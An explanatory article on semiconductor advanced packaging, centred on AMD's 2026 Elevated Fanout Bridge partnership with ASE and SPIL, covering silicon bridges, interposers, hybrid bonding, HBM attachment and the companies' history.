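# AMD's May 2026 advanced packaging partnership with ASE and SPIL in Taiwan

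## How chips are joined in one package, and what ASE and SPIL do

On 21 May 2026 the American chip designer AMD announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan, partly to expand the packaging of its processors. AMD (2026) said it would work with partners including the packaging companies ASE and SPIL to "develop and qualify" the Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB), a technique for joining chips through small pieces of silicon. AMD linked EFB to Venice, its sixth generation of EPYC server processors.

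Packaging turns a finished silicon wafer into parts that a computer maker can put on a circuit board. A wafer is a thin disc that carries many copies of a chip, each called a die once it is cut out. A bare die is brittle, and its contacts are far too small and close together for a circuit board. The package protects the die, connects it to power and the rest of the computer, and helps carry off its heat. Advanced packaging joins several chips in one package, with much denser wiring between them than an ordinary package can carry.

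In an example package, two processor chips, A and B, lie side by side, with a stack of memory chips on the far side of B. Most of the field's terms describe some part of this arrangement.

### Why one processor becomes several chips

A and B could in principle be a single chip if it were small enough. The machine that projects circuit patterns onto a wafer covers a field of 33 by 26 millimetres, which limits a chip to 858 square millimetres, as Patel explained in *Advanced Packaging Part 2* (2022). Defects make large chips expensive well below that limit. If defects land at random on the wafer, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At one defect per 10 square centimetres, a die of 8 square centimetres is good 45 percent of the time, and a die half that size 67 percent. Splitting the design in two helps because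 the halves can be tested first and only the good ones joined. Without testing, both halves would be good in 0.67 × 0.67, or 45 percent, of cases, the same as for the single large die.

Engineers call such a part a chiplet, a small chip designed to work with others in the same package as one processor. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for the change. Each chiplet can be made with the process that suits it, so only the parts that benefit from the newest process have to use it. A designer can also reuse a proven chiplet in the next product.

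The drawback is that signals that would have stayed inside one chip now have to cross from A to B. Sending a bit means charging or discharging a wire and the contacts at its ends. This takes about ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge that the wire and contacts hold per volt. Longer wires and larger contacts have more capacitance. *RailX* (2025), a paper on networks for training AI models, gives figures of more than 5 picojoules per bit for links that leave the package and less than 1 for links inside it. UCIe, an industry standard for connecting chiplets, has targets of 0.5 picojoules per bit for a standard package and 0.25 for an advanced one, according to *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026). If A sends B one terabyte (8 trillion bits) per second, the link draws 40 watts at 5 picojoules per bit and 2 watts at 0.25.

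The data rate between two chips is the rate of one wire times the number of wires. The spacing of the contacts, called their pitch, limits how many wires there can be. *PlaceIT* (2025), a paper on arranging chiplets, gives a pitch of 150 to 200 micrometres for an ordinary package board, which leaves room for 25 to 44 contacts per square millimetre. *The Future of Memory* (2025) lists a pitch of 36 micrometres for stacked memory, which leaves room for about 770 contacts per square millimetre.

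### From wafer to tested package

Chips A and B begin on wafers. While each wafer is still whole, a tester presses fine probes against every die to check it electrically, and the packaging line forms tiny solder bumps on the contacts. Dies that fail the test go to scrap. ASE Technology Holding's *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that the parent of ASE and SPIL files with American regulators, calls the test wafer probe. After forming the bumps, the packaging line grinds the wafer thinner and saws it into dies.

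The next step is joining the chips, usually by a method called flip chip. A machine turns the die face down and sets its bumps on matching pads below. An oven melts the solder, and after the assembly is cleaned, resin fills the gap under the die. The smallest of these solder joints, called microbumps, are a few tens of micrometres apart. Woychik and colleagues expect hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two chips directly without solder, to replace them at pitches of about 10 micrometres and below.

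The layer beneath A and B limits how good the link between them can be. In the simplest package, they sit directly on the substrate, the layered organic board at the base of every such package, which connects the chips to the circuit board. Substrate makers build it up from insulating films and copper around a stiff core. Its finest copper lines were about 10 micrometres wide in 2022, with gaps of the same width, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future Of Packaging Gets Blurry*. A link across the substrate can run for 10 to 25 millimetres, but the contacts are so widely spaced that they allow few wires.

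A redistribution layer (RDL) is a finer kind of wiring, made of thin copper in polymer and patterned with light much as a chip is. SemiAnalysis put the lines at 2 micrometres in some advanced products, including AMD's RDNA 3 graphics processors. Processes from SPIL and its competitor Amkor could reach about half a micrometre, but only on the first layer. Redistribution layers can carry signals from one point to another. They also spread a chip's crowded contacts over an area wider than the chip, so that larger bumps can connect to the substrate. This spreading is the "fan-out" in many product names, including AMD's.

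The packaging line can also place A, B and the memory together on an interposer, a thin layer that carries fine wiring between chips. This is usually a slab of silicon with no transistors and lines 1 or 2 micrometres wide. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias bring power and outside signals up through the slab. *CLIPGen* (Zhu and Rovinski, 2026) models a silicon trace as having a capacitance of 185 femtofarads per millimetre, against 138 for an organic one, and about 29 times the resistance, because it is so much narrower. Silicon's advantage is its finer contact pitch, since the capacitance of the contacts in the model grows with the square of the pitch. Silicon therefore works best over short distances, and *PlaceIT* gives 2 to 4 millimetres as the usual reach. Size is another drawback, because an interposer has to extend under everything it connects, and the factory must stitch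 together several exposures to make one larger than 858 square millimetres.

A silicon bridge replaces the slab with a small piece of silicon that carries the fine wiring only across the strip where A meets B. Another bridge connects B to the memory. Power and slower signals pass beside the bridges through coarser wiring. Intel sets its bridges into cavities in the substrate. ASE and AMD place theirs above the substrate, among redistribution layers and copper pillars, which is what "elevated" refers to. Bridges use less silicon and should cost less, but SemiAnalysis warned in its 2022 comparison that fan-out packages with bridges were more likely than silicon interposers to lose good chips in assembly.

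The memory beside B is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its makers stack several memory dies on a base chip and connect them with through-silicon vias. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 pins and delivers about 1.2 terabytes per second, according to *The Future of Memory*. An ordinary server memory module, wired through a circuit board, delivers about 45 gigabytes per second. No circuit board has room for 1,024 wires to each stack, so the stack has to sit next to the processor, on an interposer or a bridge.

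With A, B and the memory side by side and joined in this way, the package is 2.5D. If B lay on top of A, it would be 3D. SemiAnalysis uses stricter definitions, in which 2.5D means active silicon, which has transistors, on passive silicon, which has only wires, and 3D means active on active. By that rule Intel's bridge is "technically" not 2.5D, because it lies inside the substrate. AMD calls its own bridges 2.5D, and most of the industry uses the term just as loosely. The memory stack is itself a 3D structure, so one product can be called both 2.5D and 3D.

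The joined chips then go onto the substrate. If they sit on an interposer, larger solder bumps on its underside attach it to the substrate, and the whole assembly is mounted like a single large chip. A lid or heat spreader usually follows, and solder balls or flat contacts on the bottom of the substrate complete the package.

The order of these steps affects how much a mistake wastes. Some fan-out lines place the chips first and build the redistribution layers around them, which is simpler and cheaper, but any fault in the layers then wastes a good chip. Other lines finish the wiring first and add the chips last. Even then, SemiAnalysis notes, the line usually cannot test the wiring and substrate together before adding the chips, and a failure in the last bonding step can ruin A, B and the memory.

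In final test, the last stage, machines run the finished package to check that it works and measure its speed and power draw. Some packages also go through burn-in, a period at high temperature and voltage that makes weak parts fail before they reach a customer. Some go through a test that imitates use in a real computer.

### Who does which step

AMD designs chips and owns no wafer factories. Its main wafer supplier is TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips other firms design. Separate firms, called outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), traditionally handled packaging and testing. Woychik and colleagues write that foundries used to compete on making transistors smaller, while packaging was a commodity service at the end of production.

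An OSAT works on silicon that belongs to other companies. ASE Technology Holding receives wafers on consignment from customers or foundries, and takes part in every manufacturing stage except circuit design and wafer fabrication. It buys most of the other materials. In 2025 its own plants supplied only 8.7 percent of the substrates it used, by value, and the rest came from specialist makers. Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, all quoted in AMD's announcement, make substrates. HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

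Fine wiring has made the division of work between foundries and OSATs less clear. Redistribution layers and interposers need lithography and copper deposition, which foundries already use routinely, and TSMC has built its own packaging lines. Its CoWoS family covers 2.5D packages, and its SoIC technology stacks chips in 3D. In our imagined package, TSMC could make the wafers for A and B, join them to the memory and hand over an almost finished product. It could also ship the wafers to an OSAT, which would do everything after that. In other arrangements, the foundry does the finest joining, and the OSAT mounts the result on its substrate and tests it.

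The OSATs have also moved into this kind of packaging. ASE sells packages with silicon interposers, and a fan-out package called FOCoS-Bridge, which has small silicon bridges embedded in its redistribution layers. Its parent defines "leading-edge advanced packages" as those made with redistribution layers, a category that includes most of the packaging covered by the AMD partnership. TSMC is therefore both a partner and a competitor. ASE's annual report describes an alliance dating from 1997, under which TSMC names the group a preferred, but not exclusive, provider of packaging and testing, and it also lists TSMC's packaging technology among the competition.

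### ASE, SPIL and their parent

ASE is short for Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, and SPIL for Siliconware Precision Industries. Both companies date from the spring of 1984 and competed for three decades. In 2015 ASE began buying SPIL's shares through a public tender offer at a set price. A second offer lapsed in March 2016 because Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission had not approved it in time, and that June the two companies agreed to combine under a new holding company. The share exchange took effect on 30 April 2018, when ASE became a wholly owned subsidiary of the new company (ASE Industrial Holding, 2018), as did SPIL. The holding company is now called ASE Technology Holding.

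SPIL is ASE's sister company, but people in the industry often say "ASE" for the whole group, which also includes USI, a contract manufacturer of circuit boards and electronic devices. According to ASE Technology Holding's *Operating Model*, the group's 2025 revenue, including USI's sales, was NT$645.4 billion (about US$20.6 billion). Of that, NT$380.2 billion came from assembly and test, which includes packaging.

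The group has grown quickly since. ASE Technology Holding (2026) reported revenue of NT$244.2 billion (about US$7.6 billion) for the third quarter of 2026. Assembly and test accounted for NT$151.5 billion, 51 percent more than a year earlier. At the end of September the group had 119,346 employees and 8,831 testing machines. Much of its work still has little to do with AI processors. Wire bonding, an older method that connects a die to its package with thin metal wires, made up 24 percent of assembly and test revenue.

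ASE and SPIL run separate factories. ASE's main site is in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, and SPIL's plants are further north, in Taichung, Changhua, Yunlin and Hsinchu. A customer chooses the plant for each order and must qualify it before volume production by examining its engineering, delivery controls and testing. The group says this usually takes up to several weeks, and longer for some customers. Each plant must be qualified separately, even if the customer has already approved another plant under the same parent company.

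## 2015 to 2022: AMD's early packages with ASE and SPIL, and the bridge in the MI200

AMD was buying packages from both companies long before the 2026 announcement. In 2015, when ASE and SPIL were still competitors, ASE assembled Fiji, AMD's first graphics processor with HBM. The MI200 family of accelerators for scientific computing and AI, which AMD introduced in November 2021, used a silicon-bridge package from SPIL that AMD called EFB.

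### Fiji, the first AMD processor with stacked memory

In the late 2000s AMD expected memory to take so much of a graphics card's power that too little would be left for computing. Bryan Black, one of the project's leaders, said in Tech Design Forum's *Mounting Fiji* that the company's answer was a very wide connection running slowly. Fiji had 4,096 data wires between the processor and its four memory stacks, with a clock of 500 megahertz. Macri (2015) reported in *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture* that the new memory provided 60 percent more bandwidth than the older GDDR5 for 60 percent less power, which is four times the bandwidth per watt.

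That many wires required a silicon interposer. Fiji's interposer measured 1,011 square millimetres, more than a lithography machine can expose at once. The package held 22 pieces of silicon: the interposer, the processor and four memory stacks of five dies each.

The trade site 3D InCites reported at the launch that TSMC made the processor, the Taiwanese foundry UMC the interposer and SK Hynix the memory. ASE and Amkor were the packaging partners, with ASE named as product integrator. Bill Chen, an ASE fellow, said that ASE had integrated the processor with the memory stacks. UMC (2015) confirmed that it had made the interposer's through-silicon vias with its own process. So ASE joined the chips, but the fine wiring between them was in the finished silicon interposer that UMC supplied. With EFB, the packaging company makes most of the interposer itself.

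Accounts differ on when the collaboration began. AMD (2025) dates its work with ASE on 2.5D packaging to 2007. Calvin Cheung, an ASE vice president, said in 2015 that the two companies first met about the project in 2010, and that ASE had expected it to become "another tombstone on the roadside." According to Black's timeline, AMD started in 2007, working mainly in its own laboratories and with Germany's Fraunhofer Institute. AMD's programme probably began in 2007, with ASE joining in 2010.

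AMD built about 15 prototypes, but none convinced the team that the design was worth a large investment until 2012. The engineers then found it too expensive and cut the cost by about half. Black said they had expected to struggle with vias and microbumps, but found it harder to build a supply chain in which foundries, packaging companies and memory makers took on new roles.

### How the MI200 package goes together

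The largest MI200 models had two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM2E, an earlier generation of the memory described above. According to AMD (2022), the stacks held 128 gigabytes in total and had a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. A silicon interposer would have had to extend under all ten components.

AMD's engineers explained in Chip Scale Review (2022) why they placed the bridge above the substrate. A bridge inside the substrate avoids the through-silicon vias of an interposer, but it requires a cavity in the organic material. AMD instead raised the bridge to the level of the copper pillars that connect the chips to the substrate. The bridge is thin enough to fit beside the pillars without lifting the processor much.

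SPIL's and AMD's descriptions of the manufacturing sequence agree closely. *Fan-out embedded bridge packaging for cost-effective chiplet integration* (Chung, Liu and Li, 2021) describes SPIL's version, and US patent 10,867,978, *Integrated circuit module with integrated discrete devices* (Bhagavat and Agarwal, 2020), describes AMD's.

SPIL starts with a glass carrier wafer, which supports the work and is removed later. It forms a first redistribution layer on the glass, whereas AMD's patent has a simpler layer of contacts there. SPIL then plates copper pillars up from the redistribution layer, leaving gaps between them for the bridges.

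A machine places a thin silicon bridge in each gap, with its wiring and tiny copper bumps facing up. Mould compound, a resin that hardens, then fills the space around the bridges and pillars. In the patent's example, this step takes one to two hours at about 165 °C. A grinder removes the top of the resin until the pillars and the bumps on the bridges are exposed at the same level.

The line builds more redistribution layers on this flat surface and ends with small pads for the chips. The resulting interposer is mostly resin and copper, with silicon only where two chips will meet.

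The processors and memory stacks are then attached to the pads by flip chip, with the edge of each chip over a bridge. A second layer of mould compound covers the whole wafer. Grinding this layer down exposes the backs of the chips so that their heat can escape.

A laser then releases the glass carrier. The line forms larger solder bumps on the underside, saws the wafer into modules and mounts each module on an organic substrate by ordinary flip chip. The substrate needs no cavity, and its contacts only have to match the larger bumps.

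In the finished package, data travels from a processor down through a microbump and the redistribution layers into the bridge, across it, and up into the memory. Power comes up from the substrate through the copper pillars. The bridges in this first version have no vias through them, so power for the circuits directly above a bridge has to come in from the side.

It is less clear whether a bridge also joins the MI200's two processors. One drawing in the AMD patent shows two processors, eight memory dies and nine bridges, one of them between the processors. Chung and colleagues give the same total, 19 dies including nine bridges, as the maximum for SPIL's package. AnandTech's *AMD Announces Instinct MI200 Accelerator Family* described EFB only as the connection from the processors to their memory, but AMD later wrote that the link between the two processors ran over "an interposer bridge."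 3D InCites put that link at 400 gigabytes per second, with signals at 25 gigabits per second. That works out to 128 signal lanes, few enough for an ordinary substrate. The eight memory stacks need about 8,000 data wires, so the case for bridges is much stronger there.

### SPIL's published work and AMD's patents

SPIL calls its package Fan-Out Embedded Bridge (FOEB, or FO-EB in later papers). SPIL engineers presented it in 2020 at ECTC, the main packaging conference. 3D InCites (2020) identified the copper posts that carry power as one of the main differences from a 2.5D package with a silicon interposer.

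The 2020 conference paper *Scalable Chiplet package using Fan-Out Embedded Bridge* describes a test package with one processor-type chip, four memory dies, four bridges and three redistribution layers. The article by Chung and colleagues a year later describes a package with the same set of chips but one redistribution layer. They made the bridges in an old 65-nanometre chip process, with copper lines and gaps each 0.56 micrometres wide. The microbumps were 40 micrometres apart. Lines in the redistribution layers could be 2 to 10 micrometres wide.

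SPIL reported that its FOEB package had half the internal stress of a comparable package with a silicon interposer, and no failures in a temperature-cycling test twice as long. One FOEB device that SPIL certified had a 1,250 mm² module on a 5,075 mm² package. It went through 1,200 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, 264 hours of accelerated stress at 130 °C and 1,000 hours of storage at 150 °C. Chung and colleagues then extended the cycling to 3,000 cycles, and the samples still had no open or short circuits. They attributed the lower stress to the module bending into the same shape as the substrate when hot, which lets the solder joints between them form with less strain.

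SPIL's claims about warpage, the bending of a package as it heats and cools, are less consistent. The 2020 paper claims much less warpage than with a silicon interposer, but the 2021 article reports about the same warpage in the finished packages. The evidence for lower stress is therefore stronger, though SPIL ran all of these tests itself.

SPIL certified the package in 2019 and began low-volume production in 2020, a year before AMD announced the MI200. AMD's patent applications are older. The main claims of Bhagavat and Agarwal's application, filed in December 2018, cover small capacitors placed in the spare space beside the memory to steady the supply voltage, and only a few claims include a bridge. The same inventors' *Molded die last chip combination* (2020), filed in April 2018, covers the bridge arrangement itself, claiming a redistribution structure with an interconnect chip on one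 side and two larger chips that are added to the other side afterwards. These dates do not show whether AMD and SPIL developed the package together or reached similar designs separately.

Soon after the MI200 launch, Dick James of TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, connected AMD's patent with SPIL's conference paper and inferred that AMD would use an OSAT rather than TSMC for EFB. His company had physical evidence in 2022, when its *AMD Instinct MI210 GPU Accelerator* identified the bridge in the MI210, another member of the family, as SPIL's FOEB. The report also ruled out InFO-L, the TSMC bridge package that TechInsights had found in Apple's M1 Ultra. AMD used the name EFB for the whole MI200 series, so SPIL probably made the packages of the larger models too.

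### AMD's comparison with other 2.5D packages

In March 2024 an AMD packaging architect compared the three kinds of 2.5D package the company had used. The figures below come from that comparison (Dhavaleswarapu 2024, *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures*) and are based on AMD's internal analysis.

| | Fan-out, chips first | EFB, chips last | Silicon interposer |
|---|---|---|---|
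| Wiring between chips | Redistribution layers | Redistribution layers and silicon bridge | Silicon |
| Smallest pad pitch | 35–45 µm | 35–45 µm | 35–45 µm |
| Contacts per mm² | 500–800 | 500–800 | 500–800 |
| Wires per mm, per layer | 220–250 | 500–1,000 | 500–1,000 |
| Energy per bit | 0.2–0.3 pJ | 0.2–0.3 pJ | 0.3 pJ |
| AMD example | Navi 31 | MI200 | Fiji |

The original slide has one entry for pad pitch, one for contacts per square millimetre and two for wires per millimetre, and the table repeats them across the columns they appear to cover. Geometry supports this reading. Pads in a square grid give 494 contacts per square millimetre at a pitch of 45 micrometres and 816 at 35 micrometres. In a redistribution layer, lines and gaps of 2 micrometres allow 250 wires per millimetre. SPIL's bridge, with lines and gaps of 0.56 to 0.8 micrometres, allows 625 to 893, well inside the range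 for silicon.

By these figures, EFB matches an interposer's wiring density and saves little energy. At the MI200's full memory bandwidth, a link at 0.2 picojoules per bit would draw about 5 watts, and one at 0.3 would draw about 8. The main argument for EFB is that it is expected to cost less, but Dhavaleswarapu gave no cost figures. EFB has a clearer advantage over plain fan-out because it fits two to four times as many wires in each layer. For the MI300 in 2023, AMD went back to a silicon interposer and put stacked chips on top of it.

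### Intel's EMIB and ASE's FOCoS-Bridge

Intel used silicon bridges before AMD did. Intel's *EMIB* (2025), a product brief for its Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge, gives 2017 as the start of high-volume production. SemiAccurate described Intel's method when the MI200 came out. A laser cuts a cavity in a partly built substrate, a machine places the bridge in it, and the remaining layers go on top. Intel can then attach the chips in its standard assembly flow, because only the substrate differs.

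An EMIB substrate needs closely spaced bumps over each bridge and more widely spaced ones elsewhere, all on an organic board. In EFB, the fine bumps meet a surface that the packaging company has patterned by lithography, and only the coarse bumps reach the board. AMD's choice of EFB makes the substrate easier to produce but adds many wafer steps at the packaging company. Increasing EFB production therefore depends on factories like those of ASE and SPIL.

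In a 2020 paper, SPIL claimed a much higher assembly yield than EMIB's and gave 5 micrometres as the finest line possible with EMIB. That figure presumably refers to the organic wiring around the bridge, since Intel makes the bridge in a chip process. The comparison is also old. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports a bump pitch of 45 micrometres in Intel's Granite Rapids server processors and 35 to 36 in a package that Intel has validated. This is the same range that AMD gave for EFB.

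ASE's FOCoS-Bridge is much closer to EFB. An overview in Chip Scale Review (2022) grouped the ASE and SPIL bridge papers among four on "very similar technologies." *Advanced Fanout Embedded Bridge Packaging Technology for Chiplets Integration* (Cao, 2022) showed that ASE follows the same order, placing the pillars and bridges first, then adding the moulding and redistribution layers, and attaching the processor and memory last. The larger of ASE's two test packages had two processors, four memory stacks and four bridges in a module of 47 by 31 millimetres. Its bridge lines were 0.8 micrometres wide, and both packages passed reliability tests. In principle, AMD could have a bridge design made at either company, although it would have to qualify each plant.

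Both companies have since put through-silicon vias into their bridges, so power can come straight up through them. ASE's version has 72 percent less resistance and 50 percent less inductance in the power path than the earlier bridge package, according to LaPedus in *ASE Rolls Out High-End Package For AI Apps*. Chip Scale Review (2023) placed SPIL's version, FO-EB-T, alongside TSMC's CoWoS-L, which also holds its bridges in mould compound. SPIL and Intel have also put a working memory chip in the bridge layer and reached 0.24 picojoules per bit, Ahmad and colleagues report.

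### Misplaced bridges, warpage and lost chips

Lithography fixes the position of the pillars and redistribution layers, but a machine places the bridges one at a time. The bridges can also move while the resin flows and sets, a fault known as die shift. If a bridge is too far out of position, its bumps won't line up with the wiring above. AMD's inventors named placement accuracy as a problem for both fan-out packages and EMIB in their April 2018 patent application. AMD later said EFB allowed better accuracy because lithography defines the module as a unit.

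Die shift was still a problem in 2024, when SPIL was developing bridges with vias. These bridges have contacts on both faces, so they must line up with the layers above and below. Lin, Ho and Wang report in *Fan-Out Embedded Bridge with TSV (FO-EB-T) Package Solution for enhancing HPC application* that they first tried joining the underside with copper. The bridges shifted, and some contacts only partly overlapped, which could start cracks. Solder joints were easier to control and survived 3,000 temperature cycles.

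Packages warp because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. *Warpage Evaluation in Embedded Bridge Package for Advanced Package Solutions* (Wudjud, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses expansion rates of 2.8 parts per million per degree for silicon and 16.9 for metal. Between 25 and 260 °C, the temperatures in the simulation, a free strip of silicon 50 millimetres long would grow by 0.03 millimetres and a metal strip of the same length by 0.20. In a package, the two materials cannot move freely, so the structure bends or builds up stress.

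SPIL's first test wafers changed from concave to convex once the chips were on. Some machines could not handle them, and some wafers cracked. The engineers solved this by choosing a different resin and a carrier glass with a suitable expansion rate. At ASE, Cao found that the resin's expansion rate multiplied by its stiffness best predicted warpage, and that a moderate value worked better than a high or low one.

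Larger modules make the problem worse. In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested modules of about 3,000 square millimetres, more than twice the area of SPIL's certified device. They recommended mounting such modules on the substrate by thermal compression bonding, in which a machine presses the module into place under heat and controls its height. They found this method as fast as the usual one.

A flat package can still be under heavy stress. In the ASE simulation by Wudjud and colleagues, warpage hardly changed with different arrangements of bridges and embedded power components, but the highest stress rose from 21 megapascals with two bridges to 40 with five larger power components.

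Attaching the chips last limits how many good chips are lost to these faults. AMD's inventors argued that optical inspection could catch defects in the bridge layer before any expensive dies were attached. But several risky steps follow after the chips are attached, including a second moulding, grinding, carrier removal and mounting. Attachment itself can also fail. If each of eight memory stacks attached correctly 99.5 percent of the time, about 4 packages in 100 would have at least one bad connection, putting the two processors and the other stacks in each of those packages at risk.

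SPIL reported that FOEB's assembly yield was about the same as that of its simpler fan-out package, which uses only redistribution layers. By 2022, according to AMD's article in Chip Scale Review, AMD had deployed the tens of thousands of EFB packages that the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee required. The process therefore worked at that scale, but we can't tell from the number of packages delivered how many failed during production.

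## 2021 to 2026: chip stacking and memory attachment at TSMC

After the MI200, AMD moved its accelerators to packages from TSMC. TSMC stacks the chips in these packages using hybrid bonding, which EFB does not involve, and attaches the high-bandwidth memory using CoWoS. Both steps are separate from AMD's 2026 partnership with ASE and SPIL, but they are easily confused with it because all of this work is called advanced packaging.

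On 21 May 2026, the day it announced its investments in Taiwan, AMD (2026) published a separate statement about its work with TSMC. Most of it concerns Venice, whose production was ramping up on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. AMD also lists SoIC-X and CoWoS-L as TSMC packaging technologies in its "broader AI and data center portfolio." SoIC-X is TSMC's hybrid bonding process. CoWoS-L is the version of CoWoS that has silicon bridges in an organic interposer.

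### Hybrid bonding step by step

Solder limits how close together the contacts between two chips can be, because each bump has to hold enough solder to form a joint without touching its neighbour. Ahmad and colleagues write that short circuits and open joints become much more likely below a pitch of about 25 micrometres. Hybrid bonding uses no bumps. Each chip has a flat surface of insulating oxide with copper pads set into it, and the chips are joined at these surfaces. The bond is called "hybrid" because oxide joins to oxide and copper to copper.

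*Hybrid & Fusion Bonding* (Pleschke and Dragoi, 2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of EV Group, an Austrian maker of bonding machines. The factory coats a finished wafer with the insulator and heats it to drive out trapped gas, which would otherwise form bubbles in the joint. After adding the copper pads, it polishes the surface with a chemical slurry. The insulator has to be smooth to within half a nanometre, the width of two or three atoms, and the pads have to lie 3 to 5 nanometres below its surface.

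This recess leaves room for the copper to expand. A pad grows by about 1 nanometre per micrometre of its thickness for every 50 °C, so a pad 1 micrometre thick grows by 6 nanometres when heated by 300 °C, which is enough to close the gap. The pads may never meet if the recess is too deep. A recess that is too shallow lets the swelling copper push the two surfaces apart, and the oxide can peel or crack, as Chen and Gupta explain in *YAP+* (2025), a mathematical model of how often hybrid bonds fail.

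A factory can bond two whole wafers or place individual dies. Whole wafers are cleaner and easier to align, but some good dies end up joined to bad ones, and the dies on both wafers have to be the same size. For AMD's processors, TSMC cuts out the dies and uses only those that pass testing, but cutting produces dust and the test probes scratch the pads. SemiAnalysis' *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* describes the usual remedies, which are to cut with a laser or plasma instead of a blade and to polish again after testing.

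A nitrogen plasma then activates the oxide surfaces, so that they attract water and bond more readily. Activated oxide bonds fully at no more than about 400 °C, while untreated oxide needs more than 1,000 °C, which is far too hot for a finished chip. After a final rinse, a machine lines up the two parts using their alignment marks and brings them together at room temperature. The oxide surfaces stick immediately, though weakly. With whole wafers, a pin presses at the centre and the contact spreads outwards, pushing out the air.

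The last step is annealing, which takes one to two hours at 300 to 400 °C. The heat brings the oxide bond to full strength and makes the copper pads expand until they touch and fuse.

TSMC's version of the process is longer. SemiAnalysis counted five bonding steps for 3D V-Cache, AMD's first stacked product. In four of them, TSMC places the processor die, the cache die and two blank pieces of silicon on two carrier wafers. In the fifth, it bonds the carriers together.

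### Why a particle or a misaligned chip ruins the joint

A solder joint leaves a gap between the chips, which resin fills later, and a speck of dust can sit there harmlessly. Hybrid bonding leaves no gap, so a particle props the two surfaces apart, and because silicon is stiff, they stay apart for some distance around it. Chen and Gupta report that a particle 1 micrometre high can leave a void hundreds of micrometres across. SemiAnalysis gives a diameter of 10 millimetres, which is hard to reconcile with that unless the two figures refer to different silicon thicknesses or bonding methods. Even a void 300 micrometres across covers almost 900 pads at a pitch of 9 micrometres.

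A chip can still work after losing some pads. Many pads carry power and have plenty of duplicates, and others exist only to keep the surface even during polishing. But losing a single signal pad can disable the whole die. Designers can add spare signal pads, but each spare must be far enough from the original that one void does not destroy both.

Spares do little against misalignment because it affects neighbouring pads together. When a chip lands off target, each pad overlaps its partner less, so the resistance rises and the current can gradually carry metal away from the joint. Each pad also sits closer to its partner's neighbour, and the thin insulation between them may break down. Chen and Gupta cite a recommended misalignment limit of half the lower pad's diameter. For a 9-micrometre pitch with pads half that wide, the limit is 2.25 micrometres. Rotating the chip by 0.03 degrees exceeds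 this limit for a pad 5 millimetres from the centre, shifting it by 2.6 micrometres. Warpage adds to the error by stretching one pattern of pads relative to the other.

### The gain in density

This precision allows many more connections. Dhavaleswarapu gives 12,000 to 30,000 wires per square millimetre for chip-on-wafer hybrid bonding, based on an internal AMD analysis from May 2021. AMD's 2.5D packages, including EFB, had 500 to 800, so hybrid bonding provides 15 to 60 times as many in the same area. The lower end of AMD's range for hybrid bonding matches a pitch of 9 micrometres, which gives about 12,300 pads per square millimetre. Bonding whole wafers allows 200,000 to 500,000 because the alignment is better.

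The connections are also shorter, since a signal only crosses from one chip to the chip directly above it. Chen and Gupta put the energy at less than 0.05 picojoules per bit, compared with AMD's figure of 0.2 to 0.3 for 2.5D packages. The total saving grows with traffic, and AMD uses hybrid bonding between a processor and its cache, where traffic is among the heaviest in the package.

### From V-Cache to the MI300

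In 2021, AMD showed 3D V-Cache, which adds 64 megabytes of fast memory to a processor die. SemiAnalysis dates the first products to 2022, and at the beginning of 2024 it still listed AMD as the only company using die-to-wafer hybrid bonding. In the first generation, the cache die sat on top of the processor, with blank silicon beside it to level the surface. *Heterogenous Integration in High Volume* (Lambert, 2025) shows that AMD reversed the order in the second generation, so the processor is on top, nearer the cooler. The pads are less than 9 micrometres apart.

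In its MI300 accelerators of 2023, AMD combined hybrid bonding with a silicon interposer, a combination it calls 3.5D. The MI300A has six graphics compute dies and three CPU dies stacked on four base dies, which contain 256 megabytes of cache and the memory and external connections. The base dies sit on the interposer beside eight stacks of HBM3. TSMC describes the same sequence in its 2024 annual report, where chips joined by SoIC can then go into CoWoS or another kind of package.

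The MI300A uses the same CPU die as AMD's fourth-generation EPYC server processors. The die sends its data through the substrate over a serial link in the server processors, but uses a second, vertical connection to the base die in the MI300A. According to Dhavaleswarapu, the pads for this connection are so dense that adding it barely enlarged the CPU die.

Because the pads have to meet exactly, the designers had to plan both layers together. AMD made some of the base dies as mirror images of the others so that the package would be symmetrical. The CPU dies could be rotated but not mirrored, so each base die needed two sets of landing sites for them. The power connections also had to line up in every arrangement.

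ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes the risk of this approach. Every added bond can fail, so AMD is betting that it loses less to bad bonds than it would to defects in large chips. If each bond succeeded 99 percent of the time, about 8 in 100 accelerators with eight bonded dies would have at least one bad bond. TSMC stacks the chips before it attaches the HBM, so if a test finds the fault before then, TSMC can discard the stack without wasting any memory.

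### How HBM is attached

In the chip-on-wafer stage of CoWoS, TSMC solders the finished memory stacks onto an interposer wafer next to the processor, using the flip-chip method. In the next stage, wafer-on-substrate, the packaging line mounts the completed module on an organic substrate.

Memory makers may also start using hybrid bonding inside their stacks. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung tested this and found that it reduced the stack's internal thermal resistance by about 12 percent in a package like an Nvidia processor's. The change would not affect how a packaging company attaches the stack to the interposer.

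HBM4 needs fine wiring even more than earlier generations did, because each stack has 2,048 data wires, twice as many as before. On an ordinary package board, with contacts 150 micrometres apart, 2,048 contacts would cover about 46 square millimetres, compared with less than 3 square millimetres if they were spaced 36 micrometres apart.

The wires must then reach the processor. If they all leave the stack along an edge 10 millimetres long, there are 205 wires per millimetre. A substrate with lines and gaps each 10 micrometres wide fits 50 wires per millimetre in each layer, so the data wires alone would fill more than four layers. Silicon fits 500 to 1,000 per millimetre in a single layer.

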